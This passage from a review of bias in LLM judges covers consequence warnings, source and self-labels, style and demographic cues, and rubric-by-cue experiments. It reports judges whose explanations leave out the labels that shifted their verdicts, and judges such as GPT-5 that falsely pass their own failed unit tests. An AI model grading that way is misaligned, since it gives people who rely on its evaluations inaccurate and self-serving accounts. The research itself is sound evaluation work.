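Gupta and colleagues did not define "safe" and "unsafe" in their prompt, and the distinction fits MT-Bench poorly because its questions are ordinary ones. A refusal to answer one may be useless but does no harm, and Gupta and colleagues intended every refusal to count as safe. Under the neutral prompt, however, Qwen called 77% of the MT-Bench refusals unsafe and DeepSeek-V3 called 55% unsafe. These judges almost never made this mistake on the two safety sets. They seem to have used "unsafe" to mean something like "bad" when the question had nothing to do with safety.

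The consequence messages made the judges stricter with these refusals. The unsafe rate rose for all three judges under all three messages, and for DeepSeek-V3 it went from 55.0% to 66.3% with the removal warning. Meanwhile, the deployment message lowered DeepSeek-V3's unsafe rate for flawed MT-Bench answers from 73.8% to 61.3%. (DeepSeek-R1's MT-Bench results are of little use, because each comparison had only 9 to 13 responses.)

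Greater leniency alone would not explain why the messages made judges harsher on responses that failed to help and easier on flawed answers. In the threshold model, *β* would need a different sign for each kind of response. The messages may have changed what question the judges thought they were answering, so that they gave more weight to a failure to help and less to flaws in an answer.

Defining "unsafe" would presumably have prevented most of the false alarms about refusals. It might also have reduced the shifts on HarmBench, by moving responses away from the threshold or by giving the message less weight. But Gupta and colleagues never varied the wording of the rubric, so their experiment can't show whether a more specific criterion would have helped.

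### Labels for source and date

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash which of two texts was better. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After each pair, they added a sentence about each text, saying for example that it dated from 1950 or 2025, or that a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source had written it. People had written all the texts, so the language model label was always false.

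The judges saw each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labelled "new" and the other "old", and in 42% when the labels were reversed. The study calls this 30-point difference the verdict shift rate. Because the study had no unlabelled pairs, we can't tell whether the judge rewarded the "new" label or penalised the "old" one.

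Source labels had smaller effects on ELI5. Swapping "expert" and "unknown" moved GPT-4o's choices by 18 points, and swapping "human" and "language model" moved them by 4, a difference of only four pairs. On the stories, the human label shifted GPT-4o's choices toward the story that carried it by 16 points and Gemini's by 22. Story order also had a strong influence. GPT-4o chose the first story at least 61% of the time under every combination of labels.

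Marioriyad and colleagues later extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows how many points each label was worth on the LitBench stories:

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
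| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

Judges also preferred older authors to younger ones. Gender labels moved choices by at most 6 points, and the direction varied between judges and datasets. Ethnicity labels moved them by at most 8 points. These figures come from a one-word description of an anonymous author, so they don't show how a grader would respond to a student's name or way of writing.

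It can be reasonable for a judge to use such labels. A judge that can't check a medical claim has some reason to trust an expert over an unknown source, or a recent answer over one from 1950. This defence is much weaker for a short story, because everything the judge is supposed to assess is in the text. Yet the average shift across all six kinds of label was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18 points). The judge's instructions were to choose the better text overall, "considering correctness and clarity", which gives little guidance for choosing between two stories.

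### Whether people do the same

People are also influenced by labels. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) compared 556 people with 13 language models, using 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage in the same style, and participants chose the version that better matched the style. Some saw no information about authorship, some saw correct labels, and some saw reversed labels.

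| Who chose | AI version chosen, no labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Difference between labelled conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The labels shifted the models' choices in both directions. Compared with their choices without labels, the models chose the AI version about 20 points less often when it was correctly labelled and about 15 points more often when it was labelled as Queneau's.

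Queneau is a celebrated author, so his name might have added prestige on top of the preference for human writing. To check this, Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with the AI described as award-winning. They found similar effects both times, and also when they ran the models with the plain labels at temperature 0. In a second study, 14 models judged AI versions written by all 14, and the labelled conditions differed by 25.8 points. These studies asked only how well a passage fitted a style, which is narrower than asking "which is better overall". But two passages can both fit a style well, and then the question doesn't determine a winner.

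### Labels that say "yours"

A label that names a particular model can also shift scores. The 2025 study *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude grade one another's blog posts. The label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. If Claude gives a higher score to a post labelled "Claude", it could be favouring itself or responding to the name's reputation.

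Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the names. To remove differences in writing style as well, they had ten models each select 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a setting, from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, using a rubric that described each scale's levels. The judges included recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

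For each judge, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model. They presented every selection twice, once labelled as the judge's own and once as another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by between 0.29 and 0.57 points compared with the "other" label, depending on the selection's quality and true author. All ten judges gave higher average scores under the "own" label. The true author had no detectable effect.

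So labels can still influence a judge, even a recent model, when the rubric describes the scale levels. This rubric still left much to interpretation, because no description can determine exactly how original a list of story ingredients is. Chae and colleagues didn't test a vaguer rubric for comparison, so the label effect might have been larger without the descriptions.

### What the explanations leave out

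A judge's explanation may not reveal that a cue influenced its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, no explanation mentioned a label, even in conditions where GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points. The judges instead cited qualities of the text, such as clarity or completeness.

This omission is less surprising given that the prompt asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better, which left little room for anything else. DeepSeek-R1 writes out fuller reasoning before its verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for words and phrases related to the consequence messages and report no matches in 4,560 judgements, although the figures in their appendix account for only 3,460.

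A keyword search can miss paraphrases. It is also odd that this one produced no false matches, because its terms included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful answers. Gupta and colleagues don't report testing the search on text known to contain a match. The result is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning never referred to the messages.

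Some judges mention a cue in their explanations but are still influenced by it. In the six-judge experiment, Qwen3 referred to the date labels in 57% of its explanations of factual answers and Gemma 3 did so in 46%, yet their choices shifted by 32 and 37 points. On the stories, the two judges mentioned the dates in 5% and 0% of explanations, and their choices shifted by 29 and 31 points.

By contrast, 46% of Qwen3's explanations of factual answers and 25% of Gemma 3's mentioned the ethnicity labels, but the labels barely changed the models' choices. Whether an explanation mentions a label therefore doesn't prove whether the label affected the verdict.

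A label can also change an explanation without appearing in it. Haverals and Martin found that evaluators judged identical features of a passage in opposite ways, depending on who they believed had written it. A reader of one such explanation would see a plausible comment about style and could not tell that it would have been reversed under the other label.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for changes in judges' explanations when the verdict stayed the same. Five small open-weight judges compared pairs of summaries that were paraphrases of each other. The summaries had no labels, true labels, reversed labels, or placebo badges that looked credible but gave no information. The wording of the explanations changed substantially between conditions even when the verdict did not, although almost any change to a prompt can reword an explanation.

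The placebo badges moved verdicts too. Tapwal and colleagues measured the fraction of movement in each judge's verdicts that went towards the summary the cue favoured. When the judges gave verdicts without first working through criteria, this fraction was about 1 for three of the five judges with placebo badges and for all five with true labels. With reversed labels it was close to zero. If the judges had only preferred one source, reversing the labels should have moved their verdicts the other way, so the presence of a label may have mattered as much as its content. The fraction doesn't measure how many verdicts moved, and the study reports no confidence intervals.

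## Comparisons of vague and specific criteria

To test whether specific criteria protect a judge from cues, an experiment has to vary both the rubric and the cue. Gupta and colleagues varied only the cue. Varying only the rubric would not be enough either, because the experiment could not measure the cue's effect.

### The crossed design

Suppose a judge marks 200 replies to the ibuprofen question. The vague criterion is "the reply warns adequately about bleeding". The specific one is "the reply states that the combination raises bleeding risk; a mention of bruising alone does not count". The judge marks every reply under both criteria, once with a note that an expert wrote it and once without, so each reply gets four verdicts. The pass rates might look like this:

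| Criterion | Without the note | With the note | Verdict shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Specific | 40% | 43% | +3 points |

The quantity to estimate is the difference between the two verdict shifts:

(43 − 40) − (60 − 50) = −7 points

The note changed the pass rate by 7 points less under the specific criterion than under the vague one. Statisticians call this difference an interaction between rubric and cue.

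The calculation needs all four pass rates because the specific criterion is stricter with or without the note. That strictness accounts for 10 of the 17 points between the pass rates with the note, which are 60% for the vague criterion and 43% for the specific one. An experimenter who ran only those two conditions might credit the specific criterion with a 17-point improvement.

Subtracting one shift from the other can mislead when they have opposite signs. If the note shifts the pass rate by −5 points under one criterion and +5 under the other, the difference is 10 points, even though both shifts are the same size. Comparing the sizes of the shifts is better in that case. Accuracy also matters, because a criterion that almost every reply fails may be a bad one even though the note has little effect under it.

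Estimating the interaction also takes far more data than estimating one shift. If a specific criterion halves a shift, the difference to detect is half as large as the original shift. The estimate of that difference has about 1.4 times the sampling error, because it combines two estimates (assuming their errors are independent). Detecting the difference as reliably as the original shift therefore takes about eight times as many replies in each condition.

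### Teachers grading with two scales

The clearest precedent comes from human graders. In *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, Quinn (2020) had 1,549 American teachers rate a short piece about a weekend, supposedly written by a boy in second grade. Each teacher saw one of two versions, chosen at random. The versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was Dashawn to signal a Black author or Connor to signal a white one.

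Quinn describes the procedure in the Education Next magazine article *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. Teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no definition of grade level. On the next screen, they rated it again with a four-level rubric: the writing fails to recount an event, attempts to recount one, recounts one with some detail, or provides a well-elaborated recount. They could not go back and change the first rating.

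| Scale | Result counted | White author | Black author | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade level | At grade level or above | 35% | about 30% | 4.7 points |
| Rubric | Some detail or better | about 37% | about 37% | about 0 |

This is close to the crossed design, with two rubrics and two cues but no version without a name. The gap in the last column is the equivalent of the verdict shift, and it shrank by nearly 5 points.

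The article gives no interval for the gap on the rubric. If half the teachers saw each version and the analysis did not adjust for teachers' characteristics, a rough 95% interval around a gap of zero would run from about −5 to +5 points. The rubric result is therefore compatible with no bias, but also with a gap about as large as the one on the grade-level scale. The same rough calculation gives an interval of about 0 to 9 points for the grade-level gap.

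The article also doesn't report a test of whether the two gaps differ. One gap is significant and the other isn't, but this doesn't establish a difference between them, because both estimates are uncertain. The result of the test would depend on how strongly the teachers' two ratings were correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, the interval for the difference would again run from about 0 to 9 points. A stronger correlation would narrow the interval, and a weaker one would widen it to include zero.

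The abstract of Quinn's paper reports "no evidence of racial bias" with the rubric. The magazine article makes the stronger claim that teachers using such a rubric "show no bias in their grading decisions". The data support the first statement better than the second.

The subgroup results give some further support. White teachers were about 8 percentage points less likely to rate the Black author's writing at grade level, but their gap on the rubric was small and not statistically significant. However, Quinn calls these comparisons exploratory, and the sample of teachers was not nationally representative.

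The fixed order is a bigger problem. Every teacher used the vague scale first, so the effect of the rubric is mixed with the effect of rating a second time. Teachers who wanted to be consistent would have carried some of the first gap into the second rating, which makes its disappearance stronger evidence for the rubric. But rating again may have made them read more carefully, whichever scale they used. Randomising the order would have separated these possibilities, but it would also have let the rubric influence some of the grade-level ratings, which Quinn wanted to avoid.

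The scales differ in more than precision. Quinn notes that one has seven points and the other four, which might affect how much bias shows up. "Grade level" also invites a comparison with other second-graders and could cover spelling, grammar, organisation or creativity, while the rubric covers only how well the boy recounts an event. The rubric might have reduced the gap by defining the standard, or by leaving out the qualities on which teachers judged the two authors differently.

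The threshold model helps with one alternative explanation. About 35% and 37% of teachers passed the "Connor" version on the two scales, so it was about equally far from the threshold on both. If the rubric did reduce the gap, moving the writing away from the threshold can't be the reason, and the name must have carried less weight. (This relies on Quinn's choice of where to cut each scale, though the article says other analytic choices gave similar results.)

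Even if the effect is real, it may not apply when teachers mark their own pupils' work, because they know more about those pupils than a brother's name. Quinn suggests that the closest match to the study is anonymous marking, such as in state writing exams, where clues in the text may reveal who wrote it. LLM judges usually mark under the same conditions.

### Writing style in three subjects

A student's writing style can be a cue even when their name is absent. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 Python programming tasks and 20 essay prompts. They then rewrote each answer with grammar and spelling errors, in informal language, and in phrasing that imitated a non-native speaker, trying to keep the content the same in all three versions. An informal algebra answer began "u gotta subtract 5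 from both sides".

Two open-weight models, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, each graded the 60 original answers and the 180 rewritten ones, for 480 gradings in total. The prompt used the same 1-to-10 scale in every subject. A 10 meant "perfectly correct and complete", a 6 or 7 meant partially correct with something missing, and a 1 meant completely wrong. The prompt also included an instruction not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English.

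Both models still took points off the essays:

| Change to the essay | LLaMA 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Average | −1.28 | −0.80 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, the only significant penalty was the 0.40 points Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Jadhav and colleagues' overall averages imply that scores in those two subjects typically changed by about 0.07 points for LLaMA and 0.13 for Qwen, counting both increases and decreases.

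LLaMA's penalty for informal essays was also nearly uniform. Jadhav and colleagues report a Cohen's *d* of 4.25, which here is the average deduction divided by the standard deviation of the deductions, so the standard deviation was only about 0.45 points. Since scores were whole numbers, LLaMA must have deducted exactly two points from at least 16 of the 20 essays. Informality therefore worked more like an unwritten criterion with a fixed deduction than a weak cue that matters only for borderline work.

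Jadhav and colleagues conclude that instructions in the prompt fail to prevent the bias. The penalties show that the instructions were not enough, but the experiment included no prompt without them, so it can't show whether they helped. LLaMA deducted two points with the instructions and might have deducted two or three without them.

They also describe a "subjectivity gradient", in which bias grows as grading becomes more subjective. The rubric was the same in all three subjects, so this gradient is not direct evidence for specific criteria. The task varied, and so did how far the rubric determined a score. "Perfectly correct and complete" has a fairly definite meaning for an equation with one solution, but it leaves most of the standard to the judge when the task is an argumentative essay.

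A casual rewrite is also more likely to weaken an essay than a math solution. If a student solves an equation in slang, the judge can still compare *x* = 4 with the right answer. An essay consists almost entirely of its wording, so rewriting it can weaken the argument even if the writer tries carefully to preserve it. Jadhav and colleagues don't report an independent check that the rewrites preserved the content.

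The mathematics result is also weak evidence of robustness because both models gave nearly perfect scores to most of the answers, and a model that does this will appear unaffected by style. Their scores had almost no correlation with the researchers' scores (0.00 for LLaMA and −0.04 for Qwen), which averaged 9.0, so the researchers had found faults that the models missed. The programming result is better evidence because the correlation there was about 0.48 for both models.

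A direct test would have the judge score each original and rewritten essay twice, once on the general scale and once against specific items such as "gives at least two reasons for its main claim". If informal essays still lost points on an item like that, the general scale's vagueness could not fully explain the lower scores.

### Factual and open-ended tasks

Two larger studies also compare kinds of task. The first, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses a framework called CALM to test LLM judges for 12 kinds of bias. For most of these biases, a judge compares two answers, then compares them again after a change that should not affect the verdict, such as adding a fake citation or a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer. The main measure is the share of verdicts that stay the same.

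Ye and colleagues report more pronounced bias on pairs of answers from human-preference datasets, which include role-play and coding requests, than on pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions. But they tested different biases on the two sets. The following table averages their results over six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The last column shows how often the judge gave the same verdict when it repeated the comparison unchanged.

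| Change | Questions | Verdict unchanged | Unchanged on plain repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reasoning added | Factual | 96% | 99% |
| Answer made longer | Factual | 92% | 99% |
| Emotional tone added | Factual | 69% | 99% |
| Model names shown | Preference | 86% | 90% |
| Author's identity stated | Preference | 81% | 90% |
| Fake citation added | Preference | 79% | 90% |
| Irrelevant detail added | Preference | 78% | 90% |
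| Order swapped | Preference | 76% | 90% |
| Majority opinion stated | Preference | 69% | 90% |

On average, 86% of verdicts survived on the factual questions and 78% on the preference questions. That seems to support Ye and colleagues' conclusion. However, the judges were also less consistent on the preference questions when nothing had changed. Measured from the plain repeats, the drops are about 13 points for factual questions and 12 for preference questions, so the difference disappears. The subtraction is crude, and a different choice of biases could easily have moved either average. (Added flawed reasoning is also an odd cue, since a judge arguably should care about it.)

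Ye and colleagues suggest that verdicts on the factual pairs were more robust because the two answers differed more clearly in quality. For each factual question, they had asked GPT-4-Turbo to write one relatively good answer and one worse answer. Their explanation fits the threshold model, but it isn't evidence about the effect of specific criteria, because a wide gap in quality would also make verdicts more robust under a vague rubric.

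Marioriyad and colleagues avoided mismatched biases by using the same labels on factual answers and stories, with nearly the same prompt. On average, the labels shifted judges' choices more on stories, but for five of the six judges, the date labels had a larger effect on factual answers. For Llama 3 70B, the date labels shifted choices by 37 points on factual answers and 14 on stories. A date gives a judge some reason to trust a factual answer, so some cues may have more influence on factual tasks, even though these tasks give the judge more to check.

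### Descriptions of the student

Researchers have also attached descriptions of students to identical pieces of writing. Most of these studies used models that are now old, so they are better evidence that the problem can occur than of how current graders behave.

In *BAIS*, Mishra describes a 2023 experiment in which Warr, Oster and Isaac gave ChatGPT the same student passages with different descriptions of race, social class and type of school. Overall scores were higher when the prompt mentioned race directly than with a control prompt, but scores for students described as Black and as white did not differ significantly. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes a similar result but calls the evidence inconclusive. Students labelled Black or white scored higher than those labelled Hispanic or given no race.

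In a later Stanford study of written feedback, Tan and Phalen asked four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders (Education Week, 2026). They first gave the models no information about the students, then added randomly assigned descriptions of gender, race, achievement, disability or fluency in English. According to The Hechinger Report, some groups received more praise and less criticism for the same essays. Softer feedback can leave students unaware of weak arguments they need to fix.

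A description of the student can also affect which standard the model uses. *Beyond the Score* compared scores and explanations for 652 pieces of adolescent writing with and without demographic information. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V2 scored each piece from 0 to 100 without a rubric. When the models had this information, their explanations often gave more weight to formal structure and less to emotional depth or cultural expression. If those explanations reflect how the models scored, a specific rubric should help, because it would set the criteria before the judge learned anything about the student. But the label experiments showed that a judge's explanation does not reliably show what influenced its verdict.

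Removing a description of the student from the prompt may not hide the student's background from the model. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that GPT-4o could often infer a student's first-language background from an essay alone. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. This is a correlation, and essays that most clearly reveal a non-native writer may also be harder to score for other reasons. *EDUBIAS* (Rooein, Benedetto and Hovy, 2026) compared implicit and explicit signals more directly, using six models to assess 40 essays under three conditions.

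### An experiment with all four conditions

No full paper appears to have run the crossed design with LLM graders and tested the difference between the two shifts. Researchers can run enough prompts to do so. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) crossed 15 descriptions of a student with nine amounts of background information and collected 243,000 responses from six models. However, it varied how much information the models received about the student, not the standard they applied.

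The closest match is a conference presentation, *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*. In May 2025, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 adolescents on a 100-point scale. Both models scored each text under four conditions: no rubric or demographic information, demographic information only, a rubric only, and both. The rubric had five criteria, each scored on a four-point scale. The demographic information combined real details, such as race and gender identity, with simulated social class and religion.

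The summary reports coefficients of +2.22 points for demographic information, −3.04 for the rubric and +0.50 for the two together. It says that the last figure was not significantly different from the condition with neither, which suggests that all three are comparisons with that condition. On this reading, the results are:

| Prompt | Without demographic information | With demographic information | Shift |
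|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0 (baseline) | +2.22 | +2.22 |
| Rubric | −3.04 | +0.50 | +3.54 |

The cue raised scores by 1.32 points more when the judges had the rubric. If the 0.50 is instead a separate interaction term, the shift with the rubric is 2.72 points, which is still larger than the shift without it. Under either reading, there is no sign that the rubric protected the scores.

The rubric made the judges stricter and the demographic information made them more lenient, so the average score ended up close to the baseline. A shorter summary of the study, *Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, says that the two effects "offset each other", but this is true only of the average. A student described to the judge would still score higher than one who submitted the same text without a description.

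If the first reading is right, the increase of 1.32 points is probably not just noise. The reported *p*-value of .054 for the 0.50 coefficient implies a standard error of about 0.26. If all four conditions were equally noisy, the 95% interval for the increase would run from about 0.6 to 2.0 points. Because this calculation relies on a short summary and a standard statistical model, it justifies running a better experiment but doesn't justify avoiding rubrics.

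The experiment has several weaknesses. The condition without a rubric asked for a score out of 100, while the rubric built that score from four-point criteria, so the two scales had different step sizes. The criteria may themselves have been vague, since they came partly from the 6+1 Traits of Writing framework, which covers broad qualities of writing, but the summary doesn't give their wording. The experiment had no placebo description, so any added personal detail might have raised the scores. Averaging over all students could also hide shifts in opposite directions for different groups.

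The summary reports that, without the rubric, scores rose for several groups, including by 1.73 points for white students and 2.16 for mixed-race students, but did not change significantly for Black or Asian students. It gives no matching figures with the rubric, so these results can't show whether the rubric made treatment of the groups more equal. The lack of a significant change for Black and Asian students is also weak evidence that the cue affected them differently, just as a non-significant gap on Quinn's rubric is weak evidence of no gap.

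The rubric did improve agreement between the two models, whose scores correlated most strongly, at 0.76, when they had the rubric and no demographic information. With both, the correlation fell to 0.38. ChatGPT-4o was more sensitive to the rubric, and DeepSeek-V2 to the demographic information. High agreement without demographic information would therefore have been a poor predictor of how these judges behaved once the prompt described the student. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics reports a similar reversal, in which rubrics raise judges' accuracy on standard samples and lower it on adversarial ones.

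## Biases that persist under objective criteria

An LLM judge may be biased even when a criterion has only one correct verdict. It may be unable to work out that verdict and have to guess, or it may work out the verdict and then return the opposite one because a cue contradicts it. Researchers have measured both problems with tasks that a program can grade.

### Judging a program without running it

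Pombal and colleagues turned unit tests into rubric items, each comparing a program's output with the expected answer. Each item was clearly either met or not, but it was hard to check because the judges had to predict the output by reading the code. Slightly older models were poor at a similar task. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) tested whether three models could tell, without test cases, if programs from the HumanEval benchmark met their written requirements. With a plain prompt, their accuracy ranged from 52% for GPT-4o to 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

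Pombal and colleagues had twelve models answer the same tasks and then judge their own and one another's answers. LiveCodeBench supplied 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and IFEval 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. No program can check HealthBench's medical criteria, so the reference there was the majority verdict of five judges.

### A ratio for self-preference

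A judge that wrongly passes many of its own failed items may simply be lenient with everyone. Pombal and colleagues therefore divide one false-pass rate by another:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failed items that the judge marks as met) / (average share of unrelated models' failed items that it marks as met)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The lower half leaves out models from the judge's own family, because a judge may favour those too.

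GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of these as passed, or 38.0%. For the ten unrelated models, its average false-pass rate was 1.88%. The ratio is therefore 38.0/1.88, or about 20. The table compares six of the judges on LiveCodeBench:

| Judge | Accuracy | False passes, own failed tests | False passes, unrelated models' failed tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
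| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it made so few mistakes when judging other models. Its two false-pass rates differ by 36 points, compared with 20 points for Llama 4 Maverick, whose ratio is only 1.3.

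The effect on GPT-5's score is also much smaller than a ratio of 20 suggests. The 128 false passes it gave itself raise its apparent pass rate by 2.3 percentage points, while the 252 it gave unrelated models raise theirs by an average of 0.4 points. If we ignore any passing tests that it graded as failures, GPT-5 gave itself an advantage of about 2 points, which would matter only when models have similar scores.

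The 95% interval for GPT-5's ratio, from 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow because it treats every test as independent. The problems have 32 tests each on average, so a program with a bug may fail several, and a judge that misses the bug may mark all of those as passed. The 128 errors could therefore come from a small number of programs.

On IFEval, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two judges were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but that estimate is based on 7 false passes among 32 failed items, and its interval, 0.48 to 2.53, includes 1.

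The low IFEval ratios are weaker evidence against self-preference than they appear, because a judge that passes nearly everything has little room to favour itself. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 99% of its own failed items and 96% of those from unrelated models, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own. Several other open-weight judges were almost as lenient.

### Favouritism or a blind spot

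A judge can overrate its own work even when it doesn't recognise the work as its own. If a model misunderstands a problem, the same misunderstanding may put a bug in its code and then make it miss the bug when it reads the code. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes a related error in judges that answer a question themselves before grading someone else's answer. A judge that is confident in its own wrong answer uses it as the standard and marks down correct answers.

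Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate this effect from favouritism. They took questions on which the judge's own answer had lost to a competing answer and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer anyway. They repeated the measurement after replacing the judge's answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

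This control removed much of the bias that earlier studies had reported, and only about half of the results stayed statistically significant. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 33.5%, which was 7.6 points lower than for other models' wrong answers. But on a test of general helpfulness, Qwen2.5 32B still favoured its own inferior answers by 11.9 points. These were pairwise comparisons, mostly by older and smaller models.

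Pombal and colleagues applied a similar control to GPT-5's verdicts on unit tests. They compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-OSS-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. The intervals are wide but all well above 1, so the difficulty of the tests can't explain the whole effect.

But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. One might crash immediately, while the other overlooks a rare case. GPT-5's mistakes may have been especially hard to spot, since GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, wrongly passed about 30% of GPT-5's failed tests but only 20% of its own.

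Judges' recognition of their own outputs may also play a part. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open-weight judges whether each output was their own. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. The recognised programs may have differed in other ways, so this correlation does not show that recognition caused the higher ratio.

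The choice of remedy depends on the cause of the bias. Disguising a program's style might reduce favouritism but would not fix a blind spot. Running the program would address both, because the judge would no longer need to predict the result.

### Medical criteria and other formats

On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues corrected for each judge's overall strictness, then compared its scores with the reference. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6. Several judges from other companies also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, so self-preference probably doesn't explain the full 10.9 points. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, meaning it was harder on its own failures than on those of unrelated models.

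Self-preference was slightly stronger, at 1.08 times the odds, on negative criteria, which describe faults such as presenting a dangerous combination of drugs as safe. A judge overrates a reply on these criteria by missing the fault. The increase was much larger for criteria tagged as communication, at 6.5 times the odds, but the interval runs from 1.1 to 38. The odds roughly doubled for criteria on emergency referrals and for those on global health.

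Pombal and colleagues also say that bias was comparatively low for instruction-following criteria, which tend to be easier to verify. But their estimate for these criteria is indistinguishable from the one for accuracy criteria, so it doesn't show that easier verification helped.

Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash to check whether answers contained critical items. On answers by GPT-6 Luna, the GPT judge found 62% of the items present and the Qwen judge found 82%. This 20-point gap was larger than for any other model's answers, so if anything the GPT judge was unusually strict with its own family. The paper had no independent answer key to show which judge was right.

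In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. *K-Bench* says it can't determine whether this was family preference or a real disagreement about quality, and it calls Luna's pooled ranking its least trustworthy number.

Pombal and colleagues also compared grading formats, but only with open-weight judges on IFEval. Separate yes-or-no criteria produced about as much self-preference as direct scoring and much less than pairwise comparison. Judging one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than judging all of them together. The judges received the same list of criteria in every format (in direct scoring, they returned the number met), so the comparison shows the effect of the format but not whether specific criteria are better than a vague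 instruction.

### Panels of judges

A panel that decides by majority can outvote a judge that favors its own output. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from five model families and measured how often its majority wrongly passed tests that a member had failed, as a ratio to the same rate for unrelated models. On LiveCodeBench, using the panel lowered this ratio from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant.

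The panel still favoured GPT-5 because the other judges made some of the same mistakes. A majority needs three votes, so at least two other judges must have voted with GPT-5 for each false pass. On LiveCodeBench tests that all twelve models failed, where every "met" verdict was wrong, the judges agreed more than expected by chance. Adding judges can't remove an error that most of them share. The panel's ratio fell below 0.5 for the programs by Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick, so its mistakes favoured some models over others even where no single judge's self-preference decided the result.

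Pombal and colleagues say that the bias fell mainly because high-quality judges were included, but their regression over 2,497 possible panels doesn't support this. The regression's outcome variable is the average of the members' individual ratios rather than the ratio of the panel's majority vote, and panels with more accurate members had higher averages.

### A false note to a judge with tools

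Judges given the right answer, or the means to find it, may not use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to grade by a supplied reference answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

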